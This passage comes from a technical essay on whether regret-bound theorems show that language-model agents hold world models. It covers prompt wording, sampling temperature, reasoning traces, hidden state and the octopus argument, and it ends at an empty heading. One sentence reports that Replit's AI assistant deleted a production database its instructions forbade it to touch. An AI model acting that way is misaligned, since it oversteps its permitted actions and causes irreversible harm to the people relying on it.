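Asking the model how often button A opens the door would be easier, and an answer of "about 30%" would be evidence that it can predict whether the door will open, but the theorem does not apply to such answers. The regret bound ties the model's choices to the latch because pressing the wrong button lowers its success rate, whereas stating the wrong odds does not. The model might have copied the answer from a manual and be unable to use it, or it might press the right buttons but misreport the odds.

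If researchers treat the answer as an action and a correct answer as the goal, they would have to compare the model's answers with the true odds to check its competence at that goal. That comparison would test the world model directly, so they would not need the theorem.

Language models' decisions do not always match their statements, though the mismatch is smaller in stronger models. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a disease and for a diagnosis. If the stated probability captured all the information the model had about whether the patient was ill, adding the diagnosis would not improve a prediction of the illness. Adding it did improve the prediction in all 16 combinations of model and data set. It reduced the prediction error by an average of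 about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, although some of these averages are statistically uncertain.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for a single number that would account for a model's answers to 16 different questions about the same case. They found one for the most capable models, and those models' own stated probabilities had over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all their answers. Weaker models acted much less consistently.

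These results suggest that asking a strong model for the odds is a reasonable shortcut. But the decisions in both studies were text with no consequences, so the studies compare two kinds of answer. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) comes closer to the theorem's method. It infers a model's beliefs from the options the model selects as it searches, on the grounds that models tend not to state their beliefs fully.

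### The same goal in different words

A formal goal has one meaning, but users phrase the same request in many ways. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, measured how rephrasing affects success in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They rewrote 226 instructions in 29 ways, so that "put a book in sidetable" might become "put a novel in the end table". Every model tested lost between 21% and 52% of its original success rate. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on the original wordings dropped from 95.8% to 61.8%. A 24-billion-parameter model without that training dropped less, from 80.7% to 63.8%, and ended up ahead of the smaller model.

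Synonyms for objects caused most of the drop in performance. The 7-billion-parameter models matched a synonym to the right label nearly 80% of the time when given a full list of the objects' labels, yet those trained with reinforcement learning typically completed fewer than 20% of the tasks that used synonyms. The agents often saw the right object but did not take it. Kim and colleagues attribute this to agents discovering objects gradually. An agent looking for a "novel" that sees a "book" has to decide whether this is the right object or whether something labelled "novel" is in a drawer it has not opened.

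They then added a small program that replaces the user's word with the matching label once a match seems likely enough. With the model's weights unchanged, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rose from 61.8% to 77.4%. The model therefore already had much of what it needed for the tasks, but a poor template had hidden it. This fits the view that each template defines its own policy. It is also a reason not to conclude from results under one wording that the model lacks an ability or that it has that ability in general.

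Kim and colleagues tested only models of up to 24 billion parameters, and the strongest models may be more consistent. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision in three forms. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability exceeds 20%, to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to take a bet that wins four points or loses one. These forms are equivalent for an agent that maximises its expected payoff. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was a bet, but such differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

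Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found that their reliability had improved much less than their accuracy. One component of the paper's reliability score is robustness to rewording, which they calculate as accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by accuracy on the originals. An agent can get a perfect score on this measure even if its success on every goal depends on the wording. This would happen if it solved half of the tasks only in their original wording and the other half only in paraphrase.

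### A different goal, or a refusal

A model may also understand the request but pursue something else. Suppose it has learned from training that people who mention a shut door want it open, so it always chooses the plan in which the door opens. Given a choice between five openings in a row, which have a 0.24% chance, and a single miss, which has a 70% chance, it chooses the openings. An experimenter who assumed the model was an optimal agent would conclude that P is at least 0.755, but the model might know that P is 0.3.

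This model doesn't contradict the theorem, because its failure rate of 0.997 on that goal exceeds any useful bound. But the experimenter could discover that failure rate only from the model's results in the environment, since its choices alone would be equally consistent with a loose latch.

A model is more likely to miss part of the goal when its instructions are long. If an agent keeps to each of 20 requirements 95% of the time, independently, it keeps to all of them only 36% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. Someone who judged only whether the assistant finished its task would miss that failure. In the formal setting, the prohibition is part of ψ, so an agent that breaks it has failed. Prompt length matters more for the claim that a model is broadly competent than for extraction, because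 Cifuentes's goals stay short in English however deep they are. "The door must stay shut on the next 100 presses of A" takes one line, and with the opening press of B it has a depth of 201.

If the model refuses, it chooses neither plan and cannot succeed, so its failure rate on that goal is 1. Experimenters cannot simply discard the refusals, because the bound has to hold for every goal in the series. Yamin and colleagues had a similar problem in their diagnosis task, so they counted declining to diagnose as a separate action and also asked what the model would say if it had to choose. Extraction can also use a prompt that requires a choice, as long as the prompt is the same for every goal, but the result then describes the model's policy under that prompt, which may differ from the policy users encounter.

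### Odds that come from the prompt

A prompt can contain facts about the environment as well as a goal. If it includes the sentence "button A opens the door 30% of the time", a model that can compare 0.3 with 0.7³ will make all the right choices, and the experimenter will recover 0.3. The theorem still holds, but the model only did arithmetic with a number it was given in the prompt.

Language agents often work this way. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a language model predicts a game's next state from the current state, a possible action, and a written list of the rules as the agent currently understands them. Such a system has a world model by any definition, but part of that model is in the list. Other agents might similarly keep part of theirs in notes or tools.

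Experimenters can check for this by changing the description of the door but not the door itself. If the prompt now gives the probability as 70% and the model's choices shift to imply 70%, the model is relying on the text. A model that had learned about this door in training, and relied on that knowledge instead, would keep choosing as if the probability were 30%.

### An experiment that would settle the point

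Researchers could build a set of simulated doors, choose each latch's odds at random, and train a separate copy of the model on each door by letting it press the buttons. No existing text would describe these doors, and no prompt would mention the odds. The researchers would then give each copy the two-alternative goals, and the scaffold would carry out whatever it chose.

They should fix the templates before seeing any results, because someone who tries enough wordings may find one that gives the right answer by chance. They could prepare the templates as in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robot policies in which a language model paraphrased each instruction and a judge checked that the goal was unchanged. The judge made 115 of the 118 rejections, including one where "drop" had replaced careful placement, and an automatic similarity measure made the other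 three. Half of the prompts should also swap the buttons' roles, so that pressing B first commits the model to the openings. If the two halves gave different estimates, the model would be responding to the button labels.

Because the researchers would know each latch's odds, they could calculate the failure rate of every first move exactly, without waiting for rare successes. They would still have to run some goals to the end to see whether the model carried out its chosen plan. *World Models in Pieces* has an algorithm for a similar check, which gives the agent a choice between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts. It certifies a transition only if the true probability lies within the range that the agent's choices imply. With P = 0.3 and 20 attempts, an optimal agent first prefers the smaller number at r = 6, which gives an estimate of 6.5/21, or about 0.31. Plans for exactly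 6 or exactly 7 successes each work roughly once in five or six tries, so researchers could also confirm the agent's competence by counting how often its plans succeed.

If the estimates tracked the latches' odds under every template, a prompt would be a good enough substitute for the theorem's goal, at least for this model and these doors. If they did so under only some, the result would hold for the model with those templates. A copy might also state its latch's odds correctly but choose badly under every template. The theorem would then give no reason to think that copy has a world model, although its answers would show that it could predict what the button does.

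## Whether sampling randomness hides or destroys the model

Most language models sample their tokens at random, so a model that treats a prompt as a goal may still push in one conversation and pull in the next after reading the same text. Richens and colleagues assumed a deterministic agent "for simplicity", and their extraction procedure involves asking the agent each question once. An experimenter who did that with a sampling model would see only one random draw per question.

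### Where the randomness comes from

For every possible next token, the network computes a score z. The program that runs the model converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, a setting outside the network. Suppose the scaffold accepts only "push" and "pull", and the model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30% at T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 raises "push" to 84%, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 60%. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the highest-scoring token. At very high temperatures, both probabilities approach 50%.

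Temperature widens or narrows the gap between two tokens' probabilities but never reverses their order. At T = 10 the model would still push 52% of the time, and the majority of about 1,500 draws would match its preferred command 95% of the time.

This holds only if the command is the first thing the model writes. Reasoning models first write out a chain of thought, or trace. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the chance of answer y to question x as a sum over every possible trace z:

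P(y|x) = Σ_z π(z|x) × π(y|x, z).

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning traces end with a decision to pull and 40% with a decision to push, and the model always follows its trace. The step from trace to action is deterministic, but the model still pulls only 60% of the time. It might pull at a very different rate if it had to answer without a trace.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the probability of each answer given the part of the trace written so far. In the example, "pull" starts at 60% and ends at 0% or 100%. The trace does nothing to the door, so it could count as part of the agent's internal working. If it does, the theorems' π(a|h, ψ) is the 60%. Computing such a probability exactly would require summing over all possible traces, which is infeasible. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call the full distribution intractable and study it by sampling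 many continuations from chosen points in a trace.

### The bets when the agent chooses at random

Cifuentes's Theorem 2 extends extraction to stochastic agents, using the same bets as the deterministic proof. The robot with the stiff latch still has to signal "at most k" or "more than k" openings in N pushes, but now it signals each with some probability. If F is the probability of at most k openings and the robot signals "at most k" with probability q, it succeeds with probability at most qF + (1 − q)(1 − F).

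Nayebi's Lemma 1 turns this into a limit on how often the robot can choose badly. Let w be the probability that it signals the worse plan, and let m be the distance between F and one half. If the robot makes no mistakes after its signal, its regret on that bet is

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

The fraction is the share of the achievable success that the robot loses by choosing the worse plan. If the better plan works 76.2% of the time and the worse one 23.8%, the fraction is 0.69, so choosing the worse plan a quarter of the time gives a regret of 0.17. Mistakes after the signal can only add to the regret, so a robot with a known failure rate has a maximum w for each bet. Cifuentes derives the same relation as a minimum probability of choosing the better plan.

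Cifuentes illustrates the proof with a transition probability of 0.35, 20 attempts and a failure rate of 0.2. The limits near the middle of the range are as follows.

| k | Better plan | Its chance of success | Highest probability the robot can give the worse plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | more than 5 | 75.5% | 30% |
| 6 | more than 6 | 58.3% | 70% |
| 7 | at most 7 | 60.1% | 60% |
| 8 | at most 8 | 76.2% | 29% |

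The robot has to favour "more than k" when k is 5 or less, and "at most k" when k is 8 or more. At 6 and 7 it can favour either. Cifuentes's estimate uses the last k at which the robot is at least as likely to signal "more than k" as "at most k". That k is one lower than the switching point in the deterministic proof. It can be 5, 6 or 7, so the estimated probability is 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

The guarantee is much looser. With L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is at most

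√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

In this case L is about 0.98, and the three terms, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.05, add up to 0.23. That is more than twice the largest error the robot could cause. The deterministic theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.12 for the same figures. Lowering the bound to 0.05 would take bets on about 240 attempts with a stochastic robot and about 114 with a deterministic one.

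Randomness gives the robot this extra freedom by letting it make a bad choice only some of the time. A deterministic robot that chooses the worse plan takes the full loss in performance. A stochastic robot can choose that plan slightly more than half the time, which is enough to mislead the experimenter, and lose about half as much. Its majority choices are therefore only as constrained as those of a deterministic robot with twice its failure rate.

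### The limit at one half

At δ = 1/2, this doubled failure rate reaches 1 and the constraint disappears. A robot that tosses a fair coin before every bet succeeds at least half as often as the best possible robot, because no robot succeeds more than 100% of the time. Its failure rate is therefore never above one half, whether the latch opens 35% of the time or 95%. It chooses the same way for every latch, so nobody can learn anything about a latch from its choices. Accordingly, L in the formula grows without limit as δ approaches one half.

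The proof needs a failure rate below one half, which is a stricter condition than the deterministic theorem's. Cifuentes explains that the limit is one half only because the proof uses goals with two plans. If a goal had three incompatible plans, one certain to work and the others certain to fail, a blind guess would succeed only a third of the time. This suggests that the theorem could be extended to failure rates up to two thirds, but Cifuentes does not prove this.

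When the failure rate is just below one half, the theorem still gives a useful bound if the goals are deep enough. At a failure rate of 0.49, it limits the error for the stiff latch to 0.48 with 20 attempts, which is nearly useless, and to about 0.03 with 2,000.

Nayebi's own theorem, which limits only average regret, uses a different estimator. It adds up the probabilities of signalling "more than k" for every k from 0 to N, subtracts one half, and divides by N. The estimator gives 0.325 for an optimal robot with 20 attempts, and 0.5 for a coin-tossing robot whatever the latch.

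Averaging makes the estimate sensitive to errors that a majority rule would filter out. If a robot signals the worse plan 20% of the time on every bet, the estimate is 0.395, because the errors pull it towards 0.5. With very long bets it would be about 0.41, still 0.06 too high. Nayebi's error bound includes a term that is proportional to the average regret and does not shrink as goals get deeper. Cifuentes's majority rule gives 0.30 for this robot, the same as for an optimal one, and becomes exact as the bets get longer.

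### Measuring a language model's choice probabilities

If a model answers without first writing a reasoning trace and its developer provides token probabilities, an experimenter can read w from one query. This is not possible for many of the strongest models. According to an error message quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models do not support token probabilities. Even if they did, the probability of the final command after a single trace would usually be close to 0 or 1, so the experimenter would still have to average over traces.

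Developers also restrict the temperature. Another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reports that one small OpenAI model accepts only the default value of 1. According to a table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, GPT-5.2 allows changes to the temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI's documentation states that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support that setting at all. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists Claude Opus 4.7 as ignoring any temperature the user sets.

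An experimenter can repeat the question in fresh conversations and count the answers. Suppose a model signals the better plan 70% of the time at k = 5, about the lowest rate that a failure rate of 0.2 allows. The majority of 25 answers will then be wrong about 2% of the time. Asking about each of the 21 bets 25 times takes 525 answers, and a binary search for the switch reduces that to about 125. At k = 6 or 7 the model might be almost evenly split, and finding the more likely answer could take thousands of draws, but the proof works with either answer there.

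A scaffold could also act on the majority answer out of 25. In the same example, the combined agent would signal the worse plan about 2% of the time instead of 30%, and its regret on that bet would fall from 0.2 to 0.01. Because the combined agent is better than the model alone, its success rate does not establish the model's competence.

Greedy decoding makes the model deterministic, so the original theorem applies, but to a different policy, which may be worse. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning model as one that draws a strategy and then draws an answer given that strategy. Suppose a model facing the bet at k = 5 has three strategies. It uses a faulty one, which always leads it to push, 40% of the time, and two sound ones, which always lead it to pull, 30% of the time each. Pulling is right, so the model has a regret of 0.27 when it samples. If greedy decoding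 follows the most likely strategy, the model always pushes, and its regret is 0.67.

The reverse can also happen. If the most likely strategy is sound and the model's errors are spread over several unlikely ones, greedy decoding might outperform sampling on every bet.

### Random moves between attempts

Sampling affects every move the robot makes, but the analysis so far has considered only the signal. That is enough for these goals, because only pushes on the shut door count as attempts and the robot has no deadline. A stray pull therefore does no harm, just as it did none to the robot with the card of bets, which tossed a coin for every later move.

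Cifuentes also gives a case in which randomness helps. A robot has to press one button in the first room and a different button in the second, but the rooms look identical. A deterministic robot that reacts only to its current camera image will press the same button in both rooms and never get through. A robot that presses buttons at random will eventually get through without knowing which room it is in.

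Eventual success can take a very long time. If a task requires one particular sequence of ten commands, each chosen from five, a robot typing at random needs about ten million tries on average. Its failure rate is zero if it has no deadline, but it almost always fails if it is limited to 100 tries.

Irreversible steps can raise the failure rate even without a deadline. Suppose each move between attempts has a 1% chance of breaking the door for good, through a slip that a perfect robot would avoid. Over 40 moves, the robot avoids breaking the door 67% of the time, so its failure rate is at least 0.33 even if it always signals the right plan. Over 80 moves, its failure rate is at least 0.55, and the condition of Theorem 2 no longer holds. The compounding-error argument concerns cases like this, where no slip can be undone, but the theorems exclude them by assuming reversibility.

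Breaking the door spoils both plans equally, so the robot's signal would still depend on the latch. An experimenter might therefore recover accurate odds even from a robot that nearly always breaks the door before finishing. But the regret bound would not guarantee this, because a robot that tosses coins could also have a failure rate of 0.55. To tell the two robots apart, the experimenter would have to score the signals separately from the journeys.

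### Whether randomness can replace knowledge

Cifuentes writes in the abstract that stochastic agents cannot avoid learning their environment by randomising, and in the conclusion that they can "trade-off" learning against acting at random. These statements are compatible because randomising reduces how precisely an agent must learn its environment without removing the need to learn it. A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 on 20-attempt bets has to know the latch's odds roughly, but less precisely than a deterministic robot with the same failure rate. As the bets get longer, the allowed imprecision shrinks to zero, unless the robot's failure rate is one half or more.

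Cifuentes compares this trade with tests for prime numbers. The Miller–Rabin test, which uses random numbers, relies on simpler mathematics than AKS, a deterministic test. Each random trial in Miller–Rabin gives new evidence about the number, so enough trials make an error as unlikely as one wants. But the robot has to signal before its first push, and it learns nothing about the latch by tossing a coin. Randomness can replace knowledge of the route between attempts, as in the identical rooms, but not knowledge of the odds.

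For a language model, it matters whether the randomness is in the network or was added afterwards. Raising the temperature until the choices are nearly even removes the world model from the policy but leaves the network's weights unchanged, so lowering the temperature restores it. Disagreement between traces is harder to interpret. Suppose that half of a language model's traces assume the latch opens 25% of the time, the other half assume 45%, and every trace bets correctly given its assumption. The failure rate is about 0.34, within the limit, and Nayebi's estimator returns 0.325, as it would for an optimal robot. The policy as a whole contains a good estimate of the odds, but in each run the language model acts on an estimate that is off by ten percentage points.

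An experimenter could detect this from the choice probabilities alone. The model would split its choices evenly at every k from 5 to 8, whereas a model that correctly represented the odds but made arithmetic errors at a constant rate would switch its preferred choice abruptly between 6 and 7.

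## Whether a model learned from text is a model of the world or of the text

In most of the cases so far, the agent could see the door. A language model learned about doors from text, and when it acts, it usually receives the result as text too. If its choices show that it has a predictive model, that model might predict what doors do, or only what texts about doors contain.

### Doors, terminals and documents

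A system trained on text could model the physical world, where the transition probabilities describe how things like latches and hinges behave. It could also model a textual environment such as a computer terminal, where much of the state consists of text files. Or it could model the distribution of documents, meaning how likely people are to follow one passage with another. A reader's actions don't change what a document says next, so a model of documents alone is not a world model in the theorems' sense.

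A perfect model of documents can be badly wrong about the world. Suppose a latch opens on 30% of pushes, and the people who use it write a complaint about every failure but mention only one success in ten. Out of 1,000 pushes, they report about 700 failures and 30 successes. The latch opens in about 4% of the pushes they describe, and a perfect model of their documents would predict that rate.

What people write doesn't always match what is common in the world, because they often leave out the obvious. Researchers call this reporting bias. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the example that people seldom bother to write that a dog has four legs. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) looks for the same bias in language models' judgements of typical colour.

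An agent that relied on the 4% would do badly on the bets in the necessity theorems. It would bet on "at most 1 opening in 20 pushes", expecting to win about 80% of the time, but it would win less than 1% of the time. An agent that does well on bets about the door itself must have corrected for the bias. It could do this from text alone if, for example, its training data included a maintenance log that recorded every push. To predict both the log and the complaints well, it would have to learn a different rate for each, and the rate in the log is the latch's true rate. So a very good model of documents may include a model of the world, but only where the documents contain enough information to infer it.

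Terminal transcripts have less of this problem, because the machine prints its output whether or not anyone finds it interesting. But people still choose which transcripts to publish, and they may be more likely to publish those in which something went wrong.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text can by itself teach a system what words mean. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent a speaker uses it to evoke. That intent is about something outside language. A system trained only to predict strings receives the expressions but never the intents, so its data lack the signal it would need to learn the relation between them.

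In their main illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it falls back on "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. When a bear later chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

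In another of their examples, developers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then ask it to run a program. Bender and Koller agree that the test is unfair, and use it to illustrate that the training data lacks the information needed to pass.

Meaning in this sense is different from a world model. An octopus that had overheard thousands of conversations about a door might know that "it opened" follows "I pushed" 3 times in 10, and still be unable to pick out a door from a row of objects. It would have something like the transition probabilities without knowing which things the labels refer to. In the extraction procedure, the experimenter supplies the labels.

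### What the replies establish

Some replies accept the reasoning but question the definition of meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the proof convincing under some mainstream definitions but not others. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it picks out, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. On this account, a model trained on text might lack reference but still have representations that carry something like sense.

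The octopus story also implies a prediction about behaviour, which has held up poorly. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) takes the argument to imply that complicated questions would necessarily expose the octopus's shallow understanding. When Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, a 2019 model, with the bear emergency, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Unlike the octopus, which overheard only two people, a language model has been trained on accounts by many people who have met bears.

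Bender and Koller could discount such successes. They admit that their conclusion would seem to be contradicted if a system trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as one trained on translations, but they then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. If they treated every success this way, their claim would no longer be about behaviour, so it could not conflict with the necessity theorems, which are about behaviour. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that the octopus test shares the severe drawbacks of the Turing test.

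Another reply is that text preserves more of the world's structure than the octopus story implies. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that researchers can map a language model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, onto a vision model's embeddings accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts from text. This suggests that similarities between words resemble similarities between the things people see. But if researchers fit the map using matched words and pictures, those pairs supply the connection that the octopus lacks. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise argues that if language models can refer to things at all, they must do so through relational structure.

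*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the more sceptical view that language models get round the symbol grounding problem without solving it. It argues that human authors had already connected their words to things, so a model starts with meaningful text and can lose some of that meaning by hallucinating but cannot add to it. This is plausible for a model that only reads, but an agent that runs an undocumented command and sees the result has learned something that no author put into its training text.

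Bender and Koller concede that their Java example has a gap because public code includes unit tests, which state what output code should give for a certain input. They reply that a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret these tests. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues gave an imaginary learner far more help, an oracle that indicates whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context.

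If every expression has the same value in all contexts, as "2 + 6" does, the oracle is enough. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the first string with the same value. Two expressions then get the same representation exactly when they have the same value.

This can fail when values depend on context, as they do with variables. The counterexample uses programs that compare a number n with a constant M, so each query reveals only whether one n is less than M. If the answer is always yes, M might be infinite or larger than any number the learner has tried, and no finite number of queries can determine which is true. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about how their results transfer to natural language. The obstacle also doesn't seem specific to text, since someone who ran the programs would see the same answers and be just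 as unsure about M.

Bender and Koller's original argument covers only systems trained on string prediction, not models that take images and sound. They accept that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with photographs or records of interaction, to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* adds that the argument supports no strong prediction about such models. Many leading models now accept images, and some accept sound, so the octopus is a poor comparison for them. But an image is only an observation and can leave out part of the true state.

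### Goals that the agent cannot check

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who trained language models to simulate text-based environments, point out that text can also leave out parts of an environment's state. ALFWorld's description of a room, for example, may not include what is inside a closed drawer. For ALFWorld and SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, they gave the simulator a full description of the starting state. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on tens of thousands of records then exactly predicted both the next message and the task outcome 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld and 98.6% in SciWorld.

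The same model was exactly right 70.6% of the time in a text game and 79.1% of the time on a shopping site. In both, the simulator did not get the complete state. Hidden state may not explain the whole difference, because the game can describe one state in several ways, so exact matching undercounts correct predictions, and the shopping site is more open-ended.

Cifuentes represents hidden state by adding a set of observations to the environment, with a probability Ω(o|s) that state s produces observation o. The agent can choose actions based only on its observations and past actions. Theorem 3 states that the guarantee for stochastic agents still holds, with the same error bound and the same requirement that the failure rate be below one half.

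For example, suppose a language model controls the door with the 30% latch, and the scaffold answers every command with "Done." The goal is the same bet on 20 pushes of the shut door. The model signals "at most 6 openings" and then pushes and pulls at random, which doesn't lower its chance of success because the goal has no deadline. In the proof, the observation probabilities cancel out because the policy ignores its observations after the first move.

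The model wins this bet 61% of the time, which is the best anyone can do, but it never receives the result. Cifuentes observes that an agent "can achieve a goal without knowing it", which is possible because the goal refers to the door's real state. Someone who can see the door has to count the wins, but it doesn't have to be the agent.

The model could not have learned the odds from reading "Done.", but it could have learned them from a manual, or from a trainer who watched the door and rewarded good bets. Its bets would then show that it had a model of the physical door, even though it had never perceived a door.

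If the goals refer to messages instead, the result fails. The model can always achieve "receive 'Done.' after each of the next 20 pushes" and can never achieve "receive 'It opened.'" The best way to pursue any goal about messages is the same for a 30% latch and a 70% latch, so an optimal model's choices don't reveal the odds. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme environments.

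How an evaluator scores the agent therefore affects what the theorem implies. A checker that inspects the files on a computer after the agent finishes tests goals about the hidden state. Success supports a weaker conclusion if the checker reads only the agent's transcript, because it then tests goals about observations.

### Betting on the next message

Nayebi defines a world model by its predictions of observations rather than states. A test T consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set W of possible observation sequences. After a history h, p_T(h) is the chance that the agent's observations will fall in W if it then takes those actions. The agent bets by reporting whether W will happen, and the report doesn't affect the environment. Nayebi calls any internal mechanism that determines these chances, at least approximately, a "predictive world model".

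Suppose a language model types "push" and reads either "The door opens" or "The door does not move". The caretaker locks the door on 3 days in 10. On the other days, the latch works on 70% of pushes. Each failed push makes it more likely that the door is locked.

| Failed pushes so far | Chance that the door is locked | Chance that the next push opens it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 49% |
| 1 | 59% | 29% |
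| 2 | 83% | 12% |
| 3 | 94% | 4% |

After one failure, a bet that the next push will open the door wins 29% of the time, and the opposite bet wins 71% of the time. If the model makes the worse bet one time in five, it wins 63% of the time, which gives a regret of about 0.12. Before the first push, the two bets have such similar chances of winning that always choosing the worse one gives a regret of only 0.04.

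Nayebi's Theorem 2 applies this relation to the average regret over many histories and tests. Let γ be a margin, so that a test counts as lopsided if the better bet wins with a chance of at least ½ + γ, and let q be the share of tests that are lopsided. If the average regret is δ̄, the agent makes the worse bet on lopsided tests with an average probability of at most

δ̄(1 + 2γ) / (4γq).

With an average regret of 0.05, a margin of 0.2 and half the tests lopsided, the bound is 17.5%. Suppose many of the tests are bets on whether a door will open at least once in the first three pushes after repeated failures. An opening is likely on a day when the latch works and impossible on a day when the door is locked, so a model that met the bound could not treat every shut door alike. The tests must include confident bets in both directions, or the model could do well by always giving the same answer.

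These bets show only which side of 50% a prediction falls on. A model that put the chance after one failure at 5% would bet the same way as one that put it at 29%. Nayebi's Proposition 1 is that even perfect answers to every such bet do not, in general, determine the actual figure.

The proof uses an environment with four hidden states, which fits a simplified version of the door. Suppose the latch always works and the caretaker leaves the door unlocked with probability r, which is greater than one half. Whatever the model types, it reads "open" at every step for the rest of the day if the door is unlocked, and "locked" at every step if not. Only these two sequences are possible, so the chance of passing any test is 0, 1 − r, r or 1. If W includes the all-"open" sequence, the best bet is that W will happen. Otherwise, the best bet is that it won't. The best bets are the same whether r is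 0.6 or 0.95, so a model could answer every bet perfectly without having learned how often the caretaker locks the door.

Richens and colleagues avoid this difficulty by having the agent try the same transition many times, so that the transition's probability determines how many attempts are likely to succeed. In this example, the caretaker decides only once, and the model cannot return to the morning to try again.

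In Theorem 3, Nayebi solves this by offering the model a choice between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket with known odds. After one failed push, an experimenter could offer lotteries with chances of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. A model that always makes the best choice bets on the door opening in the first three cases and takes the lottery in the other seven. Choosing the door in three of ten cases gives an estimate of 0.30, close to the true probability of 0.288.

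For K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error of these estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. If the model also prefers the door to the 35% lottery, its regret on that choice is 0.18 and its average regret is about 0.018. The estimate becomes 0.40, an error of 0.11, which is within the bound of 0.19. Adding lotteries doesn't shrink the part of the bound that comes from regret, so the method needs an agent that is close to optimal on average. Guaranteeing a typical error of at most 0.1 would require an average regret below 0.005, however many lotteries the experimenter offered.

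Threshold bets have to measure each prediction separately. Nayebi's Theorem 4 makes a stronger assumption, that a finite set of predictions summarises every history and that each action and observation changes those predictions linearly. The bets then also determine, approximately, the rule for updating the predictions. Nayebi expects this to be realistic for restricted workflows that an experimenter can reset.

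### From predictions to what lies behind them

If an agent receives only text and its goals concern only that text, the theorems support the claim that it has a model of what it will read next if it takes certain actions. That model may or may not identify the causes of what the agent reads.

A language model that represents the lock and the latch makes the same bets about pushing as one that has only memorised the table's last column. An observer who knows that the door has one daily lock and one sticky latch can work out both rates from the first two figures, 49% and 29%. But the same figures would arise if the door were never locked and damp weather jammed it on 3 days in 10, so no bet about pushing can distinguish a lock from damp.

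If the model also has a key, the two explanations make different predictions. After several failed pushes, "use the key, then push" will open a locked door 70% of the time but will never open a jammed one. A model with low regret on bets about the key has to get this right. Each new action or kind of observation can rule out some rival explanations, although Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

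People also learn about locks from what they observe, so modeling observations is not in itself a defect of text-trained systems. The important difference is how much the available actions and observations reveal. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* distinguishes three kinds of grounding: through the senses and movement, through reliable channels of information from the world, and through taking part in a community that gives and asks for reasons. The eavesdropping octopus could not act on anything it heard about, but an agent in a terminal has a channel of the second kind to the computer's files, because its commands change the files and the terminal's later output depends on them.

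If the channel is unreliable, a good model of the messages is a bad model of the world. Suppose the 30% latch has a faulty sensor that wrongly reports "The door opens" after one in seven failed pushes. The message then appears after 40% of pushes. An agent that is good only at predicting the message will encode 40%, while one that is good at Cifuentes's goals about the real door must encode 30%. The second agent could discover the difference through text if it could also type "walk through" and read whether it had reached the next room.

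Researchers could test this directly by giving a language model simulated doors that it can push and walk through, with sensors that give false readings at rates the researchers choose. They would then offer the model threshold bets on the next sensor message and on reaching the next room. If its bets implied a 40% chance of the message and a 30% chance of getting through, it would have a model in which a message can be wrong about the door. If they implied 40% for both, it would be modelling the text.

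## Whether measured task success meets the theorems' regret bounds

The necessity theorems assume a bound on regret, but researchers usually report language-model agents' success rates on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with fixed scoring. A success rate bounds regret only on the benchmark's tasks, which are not the goals the proofs use.

### From success rates to regret

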